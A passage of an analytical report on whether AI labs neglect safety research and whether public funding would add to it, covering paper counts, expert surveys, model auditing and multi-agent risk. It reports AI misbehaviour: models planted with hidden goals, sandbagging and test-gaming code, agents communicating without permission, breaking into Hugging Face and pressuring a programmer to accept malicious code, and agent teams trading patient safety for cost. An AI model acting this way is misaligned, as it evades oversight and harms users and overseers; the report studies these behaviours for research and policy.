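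Neglect by the labs does not mean that the field is short of money. Delaney and colleagues pointed out that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British state funder, had put £59 million into a programme on provable safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long one of the main centres for agent foundations, moved away from the subject because it had become pessimistic about significant results in time. The labs might be neglecting research that is valuable but unlikely to succeed, or they might have judged correctly that it will not produce results soon enough to matter. An analysis of their incentives cannot distinguish these explanations, because it predicts the same behaviour in both cases.

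### Newer counts

No one has settled how the labs' overall safety effort has changed since 2024. Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, running up to 2025. A language model judged from each title whether the work concerned safety. The share devoted to safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic.

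Finke warned that the count might have little to do with how the labs actually divide their effort, and readers soon explained why. It left out many safety posts that Anthropic publishes only on its alignment blog. Google DeepMind publishes much scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which makes its safety share look small. Frontier labs also rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so even an accurate count of publications would be a poor measure of how they divide their staff and computers.

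*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model read the titles and abstracts and classed 2,328 papers as AI safety. Safety papers' share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51, so most of the authors work elsewhere.

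Yet these outsiders favour much the same subjects as the labs did in the 2024 count. Interpretability (657 papers) and training models to behave as intended (457) make up almost half of the total. Multi-agent safety has 45 papers, agent foundations 27, control 9 and model organisms 5. These figures understate the total amount of research because they omit blog posts and reports, where Anthropic, for one, publishes much of its work. Each paper also gets only one label, so an experiment with a model organism may be counted under another subject.

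Even so, the pattern is a reason to doubt that universities will fill the gaps unprompted. Academics do not have to sell a product, but they need to get papers accepted, and reviewers may be readier to accept work on subjects they already know. A government that simply gave safety researchers more money could end up funding more interpretability research. If it wants research that the labs avoid, it will probably have to name the subjects.

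### What happens after release

Delaney and colleagues considered only the development of AI systems, not research on systems already in use. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) covered both in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and classed 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. They then searched titles and abstracts for words that suggest risky uses or effects, such as "clinician", "misinformation", "persuasion" and "hallucinations".

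Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' contained such words. These are shares of all generative-AI papers, not just safety papers, so they don't show that 96% of the companies' safety research ignores the real world. Word searches also miss papers that discuss the same problem in other terms. Comparing the companies' output with the universities' is more informative. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. By that measure, the universities produced about 2.3 generative-AI papers for every one from the companies, but the ratio varied widely by subject.

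| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy (hallucinations, coding errors) | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Behaviour (flattery, persuasion, addiction) | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |

Companies do comparatively well on accuracy, where customers are most likely to notice faults, and worst on misinformation, which often harms people who aren't customers. The public-goods argument predicts this pattern, though several of the numbers are tiny. Strauss and colleagues found no paper on addiction to chatbots or on people's relationships with them, although families had already sued the chatbot company Character.ai over harm to teenagers. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that researchers still overlook addiction and the loss of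 skills. In its survey of recent conference papers, the most common subjects were information hazards and hate speech or discrimination.

Much of this is at the edge of AI safety, if AI safety means preventing large-scale harm. A wrong answer about a mortgage hurts one household, though mass persuasion could hurt a country. Strauss and colleagues nonetheless criticise the whole field, blaming the gap partly on commerce and partly on a philosophy that puts improbable catastrophes ahead of present damage. They think the labs focus too much on speculative dangers inside the model, whereas Delaney and colleagues worried that the labs would neglect some of those dangers. Both complaints can be right if the labs mainly run experiments on single models before release, because they learn little from such experiments about radically different designs or about what happens once millions of people use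 a model every day.

Grants would do less for research on deployed systems than for safety by design. The companies hold the records of what users ask, how models answer and what goes wrong, and those records could embarrass them or be used in court. A grant would not give a university access to them. Strauss and colleagues therefore recommend access rather than money. Approved academics would see limited, privacy-protected samples, auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and companies that shared data would get some protection from lawsuits.

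### What experts would fund

Counting papers shows where researchers have worked, but a funder also needs to know where more work would help. To find out, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, listed 105 areas of research and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them responded, rating an average of about five areas each.

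Each respondent gave an area two marks from 1 to 5. The mark for importance showed how far they agreed that solving its central problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The mark for tractability showed how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages:

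promise = average importance × average tractability,

which gives a maximum of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question.

Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). Tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons ranked second with 20.22, and tests for deception and similar behaviour ranked third with 20.19. Several areas of multi-agent research were also in the top fifteen.

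These scores rest on few ratings. Four of the top five areas had only three or four ratings on each question. Three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead, its score would have fallen to 18.4 and its rank from first to sixth. Respondents also chose the subjects they knew best, so many were probably rating their own field, though this can't be checked because the survey was anonymous. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional.

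A more basic limitation for the public-goods argument is that the formula leaves out what the labs already do. Weapons tests rank near the top, but frontier labs already run them. O'Brien and colleagues call dangerous-capability testing underfunded, and some respondents said there was too little money to hire good staff, but the survey did not measure spending. Slow research also scores poorly under the formula. An area that needs $200 million over ten years would score badly on a question about $10 million over two years, even if it were the best use of public money.

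The researchers saw this difficulty and listed eight areas that respondents thought important but out of reach at that scale. Most concern security, such as controlling who can use a model or protecting the software and hardware supply chain. Hardening access to models scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues think governments are unusually well placed to fund such areas because few others would commit as much money for as long.

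### Too few bets

Irving has made the broadest criticism of the labs' choices. In *Reflections on AISI* he writes that safety efforts inside AI companies tend to occupy "a fairly narrow space of available strategies". He attributes this to shared tastes, groupthink, and people coming to regard the work they do all day as the work that matters. Irving had worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, and when he left for AISI he believed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside a company. He now calls that a bad take. Some research does go most smoothly inside companies, such as work that needs very large training runs or full access to the internals of the newest models.

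Irving is founding a nonprofit, Resolution, with colleagues from AISI and from Timaeus, a research group that applies pure mathematics to how neural networks learn. In announcing it, they wrote that safety research at the labs has "collapsed into too few total bets, most of which are purely empirical". The labs test a model in situations they control and fix what goes wrong. Resolution's founders want reasons, if possible theorems, to expect that a model will also behave well in situations nobody can test beforehand. They admit that no single idea of theirs is likely to succeed, so they want to try many at once.

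Irving has worked at the labs and helped develop the human-feedback methods they rely on. He also has an interest in the claim, since Resolution hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million for work the labs supposedly neglect. The published record partly supports him. Of the 80 papers in the 2024 count, 50 concerned either human feedback or interpretability, and the labs have published little on safety by design since. But this concentration is only a rough guide to how similar the labs' strategies are, because research on one subject can take very different approaches. Delaney and colleagues' human-feedback category, for instance, covers both routine improvements to chatbots and speculative schemes in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.

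The labs publish on a wider range of topics than the criticism suggests. Since 2024 Anthropic's alignment researchers have written about auditing, control, filtering training data, teams of AI agents and AI systems that do safety research themselves. Nearly all of this work is experimental, however, and much of it is about detecting bad behaviour. Anthropic defended that emphasis in a 2025 post, arguing that even if researchers cannot give AI the right goals, they can catch and correct the wrong ones. This is a reasonable strategy for a lab that expects to release another model within months. Irving objects to how many people have chosen it.

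Outside reviewers share some of his doubts. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies and gave their lowest marks for "existential safety", which includes technical research, strategy, internal monitoring and support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. Reviewers questioned the labs' reliance on interpretability and on reading models' written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". The grades don't measure research alone, and the institute exists to reduce large-scale risks, so it has no reason to be generous. They do show that the 2024 study's choice of companies matters a lot, since it covered the three that came top of the index, and a similar study of the others would probably find far more gaps.

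Some safety research outside the labs still depends on them for access to models. Resolution's founders plan to use AI systems heavily to speed up their research, and they expect some of the best models to be unavailable to the public for long periods. Labs may refuse to share those models with an organisation that lacks strong security, or may not be free to share them at all. The founders chose to create one large organisation instead of several small ones partly to spread the cost of that security.

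## Do labs neglect the study of misaligned goals and of multi-agent risk?

People who want governments to pay for safety research often point to two dangers. A model might pursue a misaligned goal, one its developers did not intend, without showing any sign of it, and AI systems that behave well on their own might do damage when they interact. Labs have published more research relevant to the first danger than to the second. In the 2024 count by Delaney and colleagues, 24% of the papers were about interpretability, which lets researchers look for hidden goals inside a model, and none were about multi-agent safety.

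### How to look for a hidden goal

A model that has learned to hide an aim may deny having it when asked, but its internal workings offer another source of evidence. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and changes the list step by step as it works towards an answer. Anyone with the model's files can record those numbers.

Researchers give the model ordinary questions, record its activations, and translate them into something a person can read. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that picks out activation patterns matching a concept, like the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers look for concepts that the question doesn't explain, such as flattery in a conversation about tax. They use these to guess the model's aim, then test the guess by questioning the model on that subject, or by changing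 the activations and watching whether its behaviour changes.

For example, one of the 56 models with planted flaws in AuditBench was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. Sheshadri and colleagues report that an AI investigator identified the flaw in 1 of 16 attempts when it could only chat with the model. When it also had a sparse autoencoder, it saw that patterns related to AI governance and criticism of government were active, asked the model about AI policy, and identified the flaw in 8 of 16 attempts.

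In 2025, Anthropic tested whether teams of human investigators could find the hidden aim of a model it had trained to secretly exploit scoring errors. Three of the four teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

That result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and four teams. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas a lab about to release a model doesn't know whether the model has a hidden goal. And the researchers can't repeat the test with the same people, who now know the answer.

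The experiment also produced a technique that doesn't require looking inside the model. The investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of a reply. A model that has learned to withhold information in its own replies may reveal it when writing as the user. Sheshadri and colleagues compared this and other such techniques with tools that look inside the model. Their AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses each time. An examination succeeded if any guess was right.

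| What the investigator had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, from many machine-written openings | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the model, from many machine-written openings | 53.2% |
| Many machine-written first words that the model's answer had to start with | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
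| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

Pushing a model towards honesty made audits worse, because the model often admitted to faults it didn't have and the investigator followed the false leads. Other inside tools did better. On the models easiest to audit, the five inside tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by three or four percentage points.

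The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of the inside tools. Questioning a model from outside also has limits. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the investigators had to work out which of ten models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models' answers alone were not enough to identify the ones that were sandbagging.

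### A hidden goal is often a product fault

Labs have good commercial reasons to pay for this research. Several of the behaviours planted in AuditBench's models would anger customers. One model invents citations, and another writes code that passes a programming problem's tests without solving the problem. A company that catches such behaviours before release has a better product to sell. But customers would find it much harder to notice another planted behaviour, a secret preference for Russia's interests.

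Interpretability in general benefits a lab's products less directly. Delaney and colleagues thought that progress would probably be less visible to most customers, at least in the near future, but would help a lab hire good researchers and comply with any rules that require explanations of AI decisions. Understanding models better might also help engineers improve them. Anthropic had produced most of the labs' interpretability papers, so Delaney and colleagues wondered whether the field was large because of one company's history and values rather than incentives that all labs share.

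Labs have begun to audit models they intend to sell. Methods from the 2025 experiment described in the previous section informed Anthropic's audits of its production models. OpenAI let METR examine GPT-5 before its release in 2025. METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The review also caught many cases of cheating. But the model writes this reasoning itself, so it is a different kind of evidence from activations.

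The labs lead in work that needs their own best models, because nobody else has the model files. They have much less of an advantage in inventing the methods. AuditBench has eleven authors, five of whom work at Anthropic. The rest came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, the training programme MATS or the University of Freiburg. They planted the flaws in openly released models from Meta and Alibaba, and took their sparse autoencoders from Goodfire, a start-up. Delaney and colleagues had already suggested that interpretability suits universities, because it doesn't require the largest models and it produces publishable papers.

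Interpretability and related work made up 32.5% of safety papers in 2025, down from 55.9% in 2020, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of publications on AI safety and ethics. The share fell because research on attacks and safeguards grew faster. Interpretability is still too widely studied to be a good example of neglect.

### Theory, guarantees and outside checks

Some parts of the search for misaligned goals do fit the public-goods argument, including the theory of what a goal is. Without an exact definition, auditors can look only for behaviour that strikes them as suspicious, and they can't say what a complete search would have to cover. Agent foundations, the research area that works on such definitions, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?*. The fall looks more dramatic than it was, because the 2020 percentages are consistent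 with a total of only 34 papers, six of them on agent foundations. Still, the subject is now a very small part of a much larger field.

Guarantees are also missing. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a hidden goal. It runs an audit that catches such goals 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and the audit finds nothing. The chance that the model has a hidden goal is then

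(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%.

The average success rate was 22.2% on the AuditBench models that were hardest to audit. An audit that weak would lower the chance only from 10% to about 8%. Even these figures are probably too optimistic, because a flaw that researchers plant through brief training may be easier to find than one that emerges gradually. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* explains why such experiments can't yet give a reliable success rate. Its experiment had one team of investigators and ten models, and the game couldn't be repeated once the team had learned the answers.

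A company has some reason to want better guarantees, but getting them may take longer than it is willing to wait. The expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues found some research areas important but out of reach for $10 million over two years. These include explaining a model's reasoning from its mechanism and extracting what a model knows but does not reveal. The British government's Alignment Project is one possible source of money for such work, since its research agenda, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, runs from the most theoretical questions to the most experimental.

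Outside checks of what labs say about their models are the clearest case for public money. METR's confidence in its GPT-5 results rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. For the later investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 records of agents' work, but their agreement with the company covered only how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) makes clear that the agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the company's own investigation was sound.

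The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, which makes their findings more credible. The check would be less useful if the lab paid for it, so somebody else has to cover the cost. The findings mostly benefit users, regulators and rival companies. A government could pay, but as with research on deployed systems, a grant wouldn't oblige a lab to hand over its records or let the investigators choose their questions.

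### Three ways for agents to fail together

The second danger is harm from several AI systems interacting. The standard classification, from Hammond, Chan and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), divides it into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

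Agents with different aims are in conflict when they reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If everyone's assistant did this, people would struggle to find a table while many restaurants sat half empty. When researchers had 15 language models manage shared resources such as a lake full of fish, even the best models avoided a collapse only 54% of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

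Collusion is cooperation between parties that people want to compete. In 2017 many German petrol stations began to use software that adjusted their prices automatically. In areas with two competing stations, margins over the wholesale price rose by 28%. Nobody has to program such software to collude, because a system that learns from results may settle on high prices if they are profitable as long as its competitor also keeps prices high.

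Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating and at predicting each other. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing their own side's interests.

### Why no single company owns the problem

In the driving example, neither model is faulty, and each would pass if its company tested it against the rules it had learned. The failure appears only when the two meet, so somebody has to test them together. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says, "No single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone." If ten companies sold driving models, there would be 45 pairs to test. One company could test the nine pairs that included its own model, but only with its competitors' cooperation, and the results would help the competitors as much as itself.

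How much companies lose by ignoring the problem depends on the kind of failure. Miscoordination hurts the customers of both companies. For example, a crash between two driverless cars is bad for everyone who sells them. The companies therefore have a reason to agree on a common rule, much as the firms in the earlier example could share the cost of research that benefited them all.

Conflict is harder to fix, because an assistant that reserves twenty tables serves its user better than one that reserves a single table. A company that made its assistant more considerate might lose customers to a competitor that didn't.

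When pricing software colludes, the petrol station that buys it profits from the higher margins, and motorists pay for them. Preventing collusion would therefore make the software less valuable to its buyers. Research on detecting collusion would make the seller's product less profitable, though it might still help the company avoid a lawsuit.

Aligning each agent more closely with its owner's wishes would not solve this, because even perfectly obedient agents will conflict if their owners' interests do. Labs have strong reasons to do better safety research on single models, but that research leaves much of the problem unsolved.

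### A company's own agents

Companies do have reason to study teams of agents that they run or sell. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), by two researchers from Anthropic and two from outside, compared single agents with teams of nine, all running on the same Anthropic model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient records were synthetic. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

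The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even with no unnecessary treatment, that would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 a patient.

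Teams often prioritized cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents'. With Claude Opus 4.7 the gap was 36 points, and with the older Sonnet 4.6 it was about one. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so testing one agent, or a team on one task, does little to predict how a team will do on another.

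Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team kept to their own parts of the program and were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe. When they noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as somebody else's. Letting the agents chat as a group or review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best results came from a written safety specification together with one agent in charge of safety, which could change any part of the program.

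This research is useful and has an obvious product payoff, since a company that sells teams of agents wants them to be at least as careful as a single agent. It also shows the limits of what a lab can do alone. All the agents ran on one company's model, shared a goal and took instructions from the same manager. If the agents belonged to competing companies, nobody could appoint a safety lead for all of them.

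### Who pays for the rest

In 2025 and 2026, much of the identifiable money for research on agents with different owners came from charities and the British state. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, lists small grants such as $150,974 to Eugene Vinitsky for research on how agents adapt quickly and safely to new teammates. It also supports doctoral students. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports that the foundation chose 14 fellows from 240 applicants, and that applications rose 35% from the year before. This suggests that money, rather than interest, limits the number of young researchers in the field, though not every rejected applicant would have done good work.

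In June 2026 the foundation launched a joint call for proposals with Google DeepMind, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Google's charitable arm. It offers up to $10 million in total, with grants of up to $1 million for projects lasting one or two years. Companies can take part in projects but cannot lead them.

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the funders ask whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem a proposal addresses. They expect market forces to deal with some multi-agent problems and others to "fall through the gaps". This test applies the public-goods argument to each proposal, and Google DeepMind has put its name to it. Its involvement shows that labs don't ignore multi-agent risk, but the whole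 call is worth less than many single deals in the industry, and the money will go mainly to universities and nonprofits.

The larger sum is public money from ARIA, which has committed nearly £50 million (about $67 million) to a programme that aims to let AI agents negotiate and cooperate securely on people's behalf (ARIA, *Scaling Trust*). Part of the money will pay for the Arena, a testing ground due to open in early 2027, and part pays for open-source tools that any company can use. In its *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026), ARIA offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million and planned three research centres, whose work is meant to replace security based on testing with security that researchers can prove.

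ARIA's programme addresses only part of multi-agent risk. Secure ways for agents to identify each other and keep agreements should reduce miscoordination and some conflicts, because many conflicts arise when the parties can't trust each other's promises. But these methods would not stop two pricing agents from colluding to overcharge customers, and might make the collusion easier to sustain. Companies that want to sell agents to cautious businesses would also benefit from secure negotiation, so private money may fund this work without government help.

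O'Brien and colleagues had recommended in 2025 that funders spend less than $10 million over two years on a small group of subjects, including environments for testing many agents together. The joint call lists such environments first among its priorities. The subject is therefore less neglected than it was when Delaney and colleagues counted no papers on it, and a government entering the field now would have to find out what the existing money covers.

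### Did lab research grow after July 2026?

Lab research on multi-agent risk was growing before the break-in at Hugging Face. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a framework for the safety of many interacting agents. In April 2026 Anthropic described experiments in which teams of agents found solutions that were more effective but less ethical than those of single agents. The company noted that the vast majority of safety research had studied one agent at a time.

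METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated with one another without permission in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company responded with stricter alignment requirements at every stage of a model's life, better-isolated test environments and much more computing power for monitoring models' written reasoning. In remarks quoted on the blog thezvi, chief executive Sam Altman has since said that the company moved a lot of computing power to both alignment research and monitoring.

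These steps increased spending on safety, but most of them protect OpenAI from its own agents and add little to what outsiders know. There is little evidence that the incident led to more published research. *Aligning AI Teams* appeared in November, but a project of that size may well have begun before July. Labs don't publish their spending by subject, so a larger increase could have gone unseen.

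The incident also gave OpenAI a strong private motive, because the agents damaged its own systems and its reputation. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation counts it among three prominent recent multi-agent incidents. In another, Anthropic's agents worked together to pressure a volunteer programmer into accepting malicious code. In both cases one company had developed all the agents, so it was clear who had to fix the problem. An accident between agents from several companies would give each company a weaker motive.

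A shortage of research may not be the main obstacle. The forum post *Safety's Second Way* argues that researchers had already proposed several precautions before July that could plausibly make a repeat less likely, including tests with many agents and monitoring for collusion. If labs already have useful methods and don't adopt them, grants for new methods will help less than rules or pressure to use existing ones.

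### The stronger example

Multi-agent risk supports the public-goods argument better than interpretability does, at least where the agents belong to different companies. A lab that finds a hidden goal in its own model improves that model and keeps much of the benefit. But if it learns how its agents and a competitor's come to fix prices, the findings protect third parties, may annoy its customers, and are incomplete without the competitor's help. This is close to the earlier case in which each firm gains so little that even an agreement among them would not fund the research.

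The evidence of harm is weaker for multi-agent risk, though. The agents that broke into Hugging Face all came from one company, and the examples of harm between different companies' agents mostly come from simulations or simple pricing software. Proponents expect such harm to grow as more companies let their agents deal with each other. This seems likely, but how much harm the research could prevent and how much it is worth spending are still guesses.

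Labs and universities already study interpretability heavily, so a general grant for it would probably fund work that isn't neglected. The case for public money in this field is stronger for theory, guarantees, or investigators who don't depend on the lab they are checking. In multi-agent research, the best candidates for public money are conflict and collusion between different companies' agents, because ARIA already funds secure negotiation and companies have a commercial interest in it.

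## Would public money add research or replace what labs would do anyway?

A grant for a neglected subject helps only if it leads to research that would not otherwise have happened. Economists call the share of publicly funded research that meets this condition additionality, and they call it crowding out when public funding causes companies to do less research of their own.

Suppose a lab plans to spend £2 million on testing whether its monitors can spot colluding agents, and then a university wins a grant to run the same tests. The lab can wait for the paper and spend its £2 million on something else, which might be other safety research or a more capable model.

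A government grant can also fund university research that a lab has already done and kept secret. Labs often have reason to hide the details of their defences, so neither the university nor the funder would know. Spending figures would show no crowding out, because the lab's own spending does not fall. The grant mostly reproduces existing knowledge, but it still has some value because the university will publish the results and other labs can use them.

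Public funders and labs also compete for the same few experienced researchers. If a grant lets a university hire someone from a lab, the number of safety researchers stays the same. If the lab raises that person's salary to keep them, the same amount of research costs more.

Suppose that £40 of every £100 in grants replaces money the labs would have spent on the same work, which leaves £60 of additional research. If a quarter of that £60 goes into higher pay for people who would have done safety research anyway, the grant buys

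£100 × (1 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.25) = £45

of new research. Each extra pound's worth has cost taxpayers £2.22. The grant may still be a good one, since in the earlier example of three firms the public gained six times what the project cost. The result also depends on what the lab does with the £40 it has saved. If it puts half into other safety research, the total rises to about £65.

Measuring these shares for AI safety would require spending figures that the labs do not publish, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

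### What happened in other fields

David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 33 statistical results on whether public research money replaced private money. Eleven showed that it did, on balance. Net replacement was more common in results for single firms or laboratories (9 of 19) than in those for whole industries or countries (2 of 14).

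Part of that difference is probably not real. When a field looks promising, governments and companies both put money into it, so public and private spending rise together even if neither affects the other. Public money can also push up researchers' pay, so that companies spend more without doing more research. For reasons like these, David and colleagues declined to draw an overall conclusion.

They also explained why agencies end up funding research that companies would have done anyway. Officials want a high success rate, so they favour projects that look likely to succeed, which are often the ones companies would find profitable. Companies also lobby hardest for subsidies to those projects. An AI safety funder faces a similar temptation, because a method that a lab adopts within a year looks like a success, though the lab might well have developed it by itself.

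Most of the studies in the review concern government contracts with companies, many of them for defence, whereas much of the public money for AI safety research goes to universities and nonprofits, so the review's totals are a weak guide to the effect of that money. One small study in the review suggests a risk for temporary programmes. Edwin Mansfield and Lorne Switzer interviewed research executives at 25 companies about energy technology. An extra dollar of federal money led the companies to add 6 cents of their own over two years, but a one-dollar cut led them to reduce their own spending by 44 cents over three years.

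Newer studies are more favourable. Fornaro (2026), in *The impact of R&D policies*, reviewed about 20 years of them and concluded that public support generally leads companies to spend more on research. The earlier reviews Fornaro summarises are more mixed. In one, about 60% of studies found that public money drew in private money. Another pooled 52 studies and allowed for the tendency of positive results to get published. It ruled out public money displacing private spending, but found that companies responded only weakly. Business Finland, a state agency that funds company research, paid for Fornaro's project, but the review includes unflattering results, such as a 2026 study of Finland which found that the cost of applying for grants made them a net loss to society.

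A case from Brazil in the same review is closer to the argument for neglected research. From the 1970s, the government set up public agricultural research centres. These led to more work on the country's own soils and crops without crowding out research by other institutions. Farm productivity rose most where conditions were most like those the centres studied.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, found that a 10% rise in government-financed research brought a 5% to 6% rise in privately financed research in the same industry or firm. If the same ratio held for AI safety, doubling governments' small budgets would raise the labs' safety spending by nearly half, which is not believable. The study centred on defence research, where the state is a major customer as well as a funder.

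*From Public Labs to Private Firms* (Bergeaud, Guillouzouic and colleagues, 2025) estimated that each €1 France spent on a programme of academic clusters led to another €0.81 of private research. An earlier version (2022) found that companies responded mainly by outsourcing research to the public laboratories. Something similar could happen in AI safety, since frontier labs bring in outside testers. But I would expect a smaller response, because universities have little equipment that a frontier lab lacks.

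Some of the additional research and its benefits will end up abroad. Moretti and colleagues found that government funding in one country also raised private research in the same industry elsewhere. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) calculated that the United States captures about half of the productivity benefits of its public non-defence research. A smaller country would probably capture less.

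### Medical grants decided by luck

The hardest part of such studies is working out what would have happened without the money. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) does this for American medical research by using the funding rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH scores grant applications and funds them in order of score until the budget runs out. An application just above the cutoff is hardly better than one just below, so luck largely decides which of the two gets the money.

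Some research areas happen to have more applications just above the funding cutoff than others. Azoulay and colleagues took the 25 applications on either side of each cutoff and calculated how much money an area would get if half of its applications in that group succeeded. They treated the difference between that amount and what the area actually received as a windfall. They then counted later patents by drug and biotechnology companies in each area, including patents that did not cite any NIH-funded research. If public money had merely replaced the companies' own work, the windfalls would not have changed this total.

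An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 more private patents. The margin of error is wide, from about zero to more than five, but a second method that did not rely on windfalls gave a similar estimate of 3.2. About half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted, an example of spillover.

The result is encouraging for public research, but it applies imperfectly to AI safety. A drug company has a strong reason to follow up on a public discovery because it can patent what it builds and keep rivals out, while a frontier lab can rarely do that with a safety method.

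### Universities and large companies

There is direct evidence that medicine is unusual. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) studied American companies listed on the stock exchange from 1980 to 2015. They used changes in federal research budgets caused by the political make-up of congressional subcommittees, because those changes have little to do with which science is promising. They separated university output into papers, inventions and trained people. Their estimates for a rise of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a quantity varies) were as follows.

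| Rise in | Company patents | Company scientific papers | Scientists employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant university patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |
| Relevant PhD dissertations | +53% | +22% | +9% |

University papers alone had little or no effect on companies' research. University inventions replaced companies' own research, perhaps because start-ups used the inventions to compete. Newly trained scientists made company research cheaper. Companies at the technological frontier responded less to university inventions and gained more from trained people. Public knowledge encouraged companies' research somewhat in the life sciences but had little effect elsewhere, and Arora and colleagues warn against generalising from medicine.

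For AI safety, this suggests that paying for doctoral students would add more to the labs' research than paying for papers. A paper that the labs ignore is unlikely to make them cancel a project, but it also does little for safety. Exceptions include the early research on AI control.

These averages don't describe a field with three or four dominant companies. If one frontier lab closed a team, much of the private work on a subject could disappear, which is unlikely in an industry with thousands of firms. Large firms in concentrated industries also have more reason to do science themselves, because they keep more of the benefit. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, found this pattern in the 1920s and 1930s, when companies near the scientific frontier set up research in subjects where American universities were weak.

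Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had far more citations for their safety and reliability research than any of the American universities they tracked. The labs may do some of this research because universities could not supply it, and they would have less reason to do it if universities were stronger. Public funding is therefore more likely to replace companies' own research here than in an ordinary industry, at least for research that the labs need.

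### Paying more for the same people

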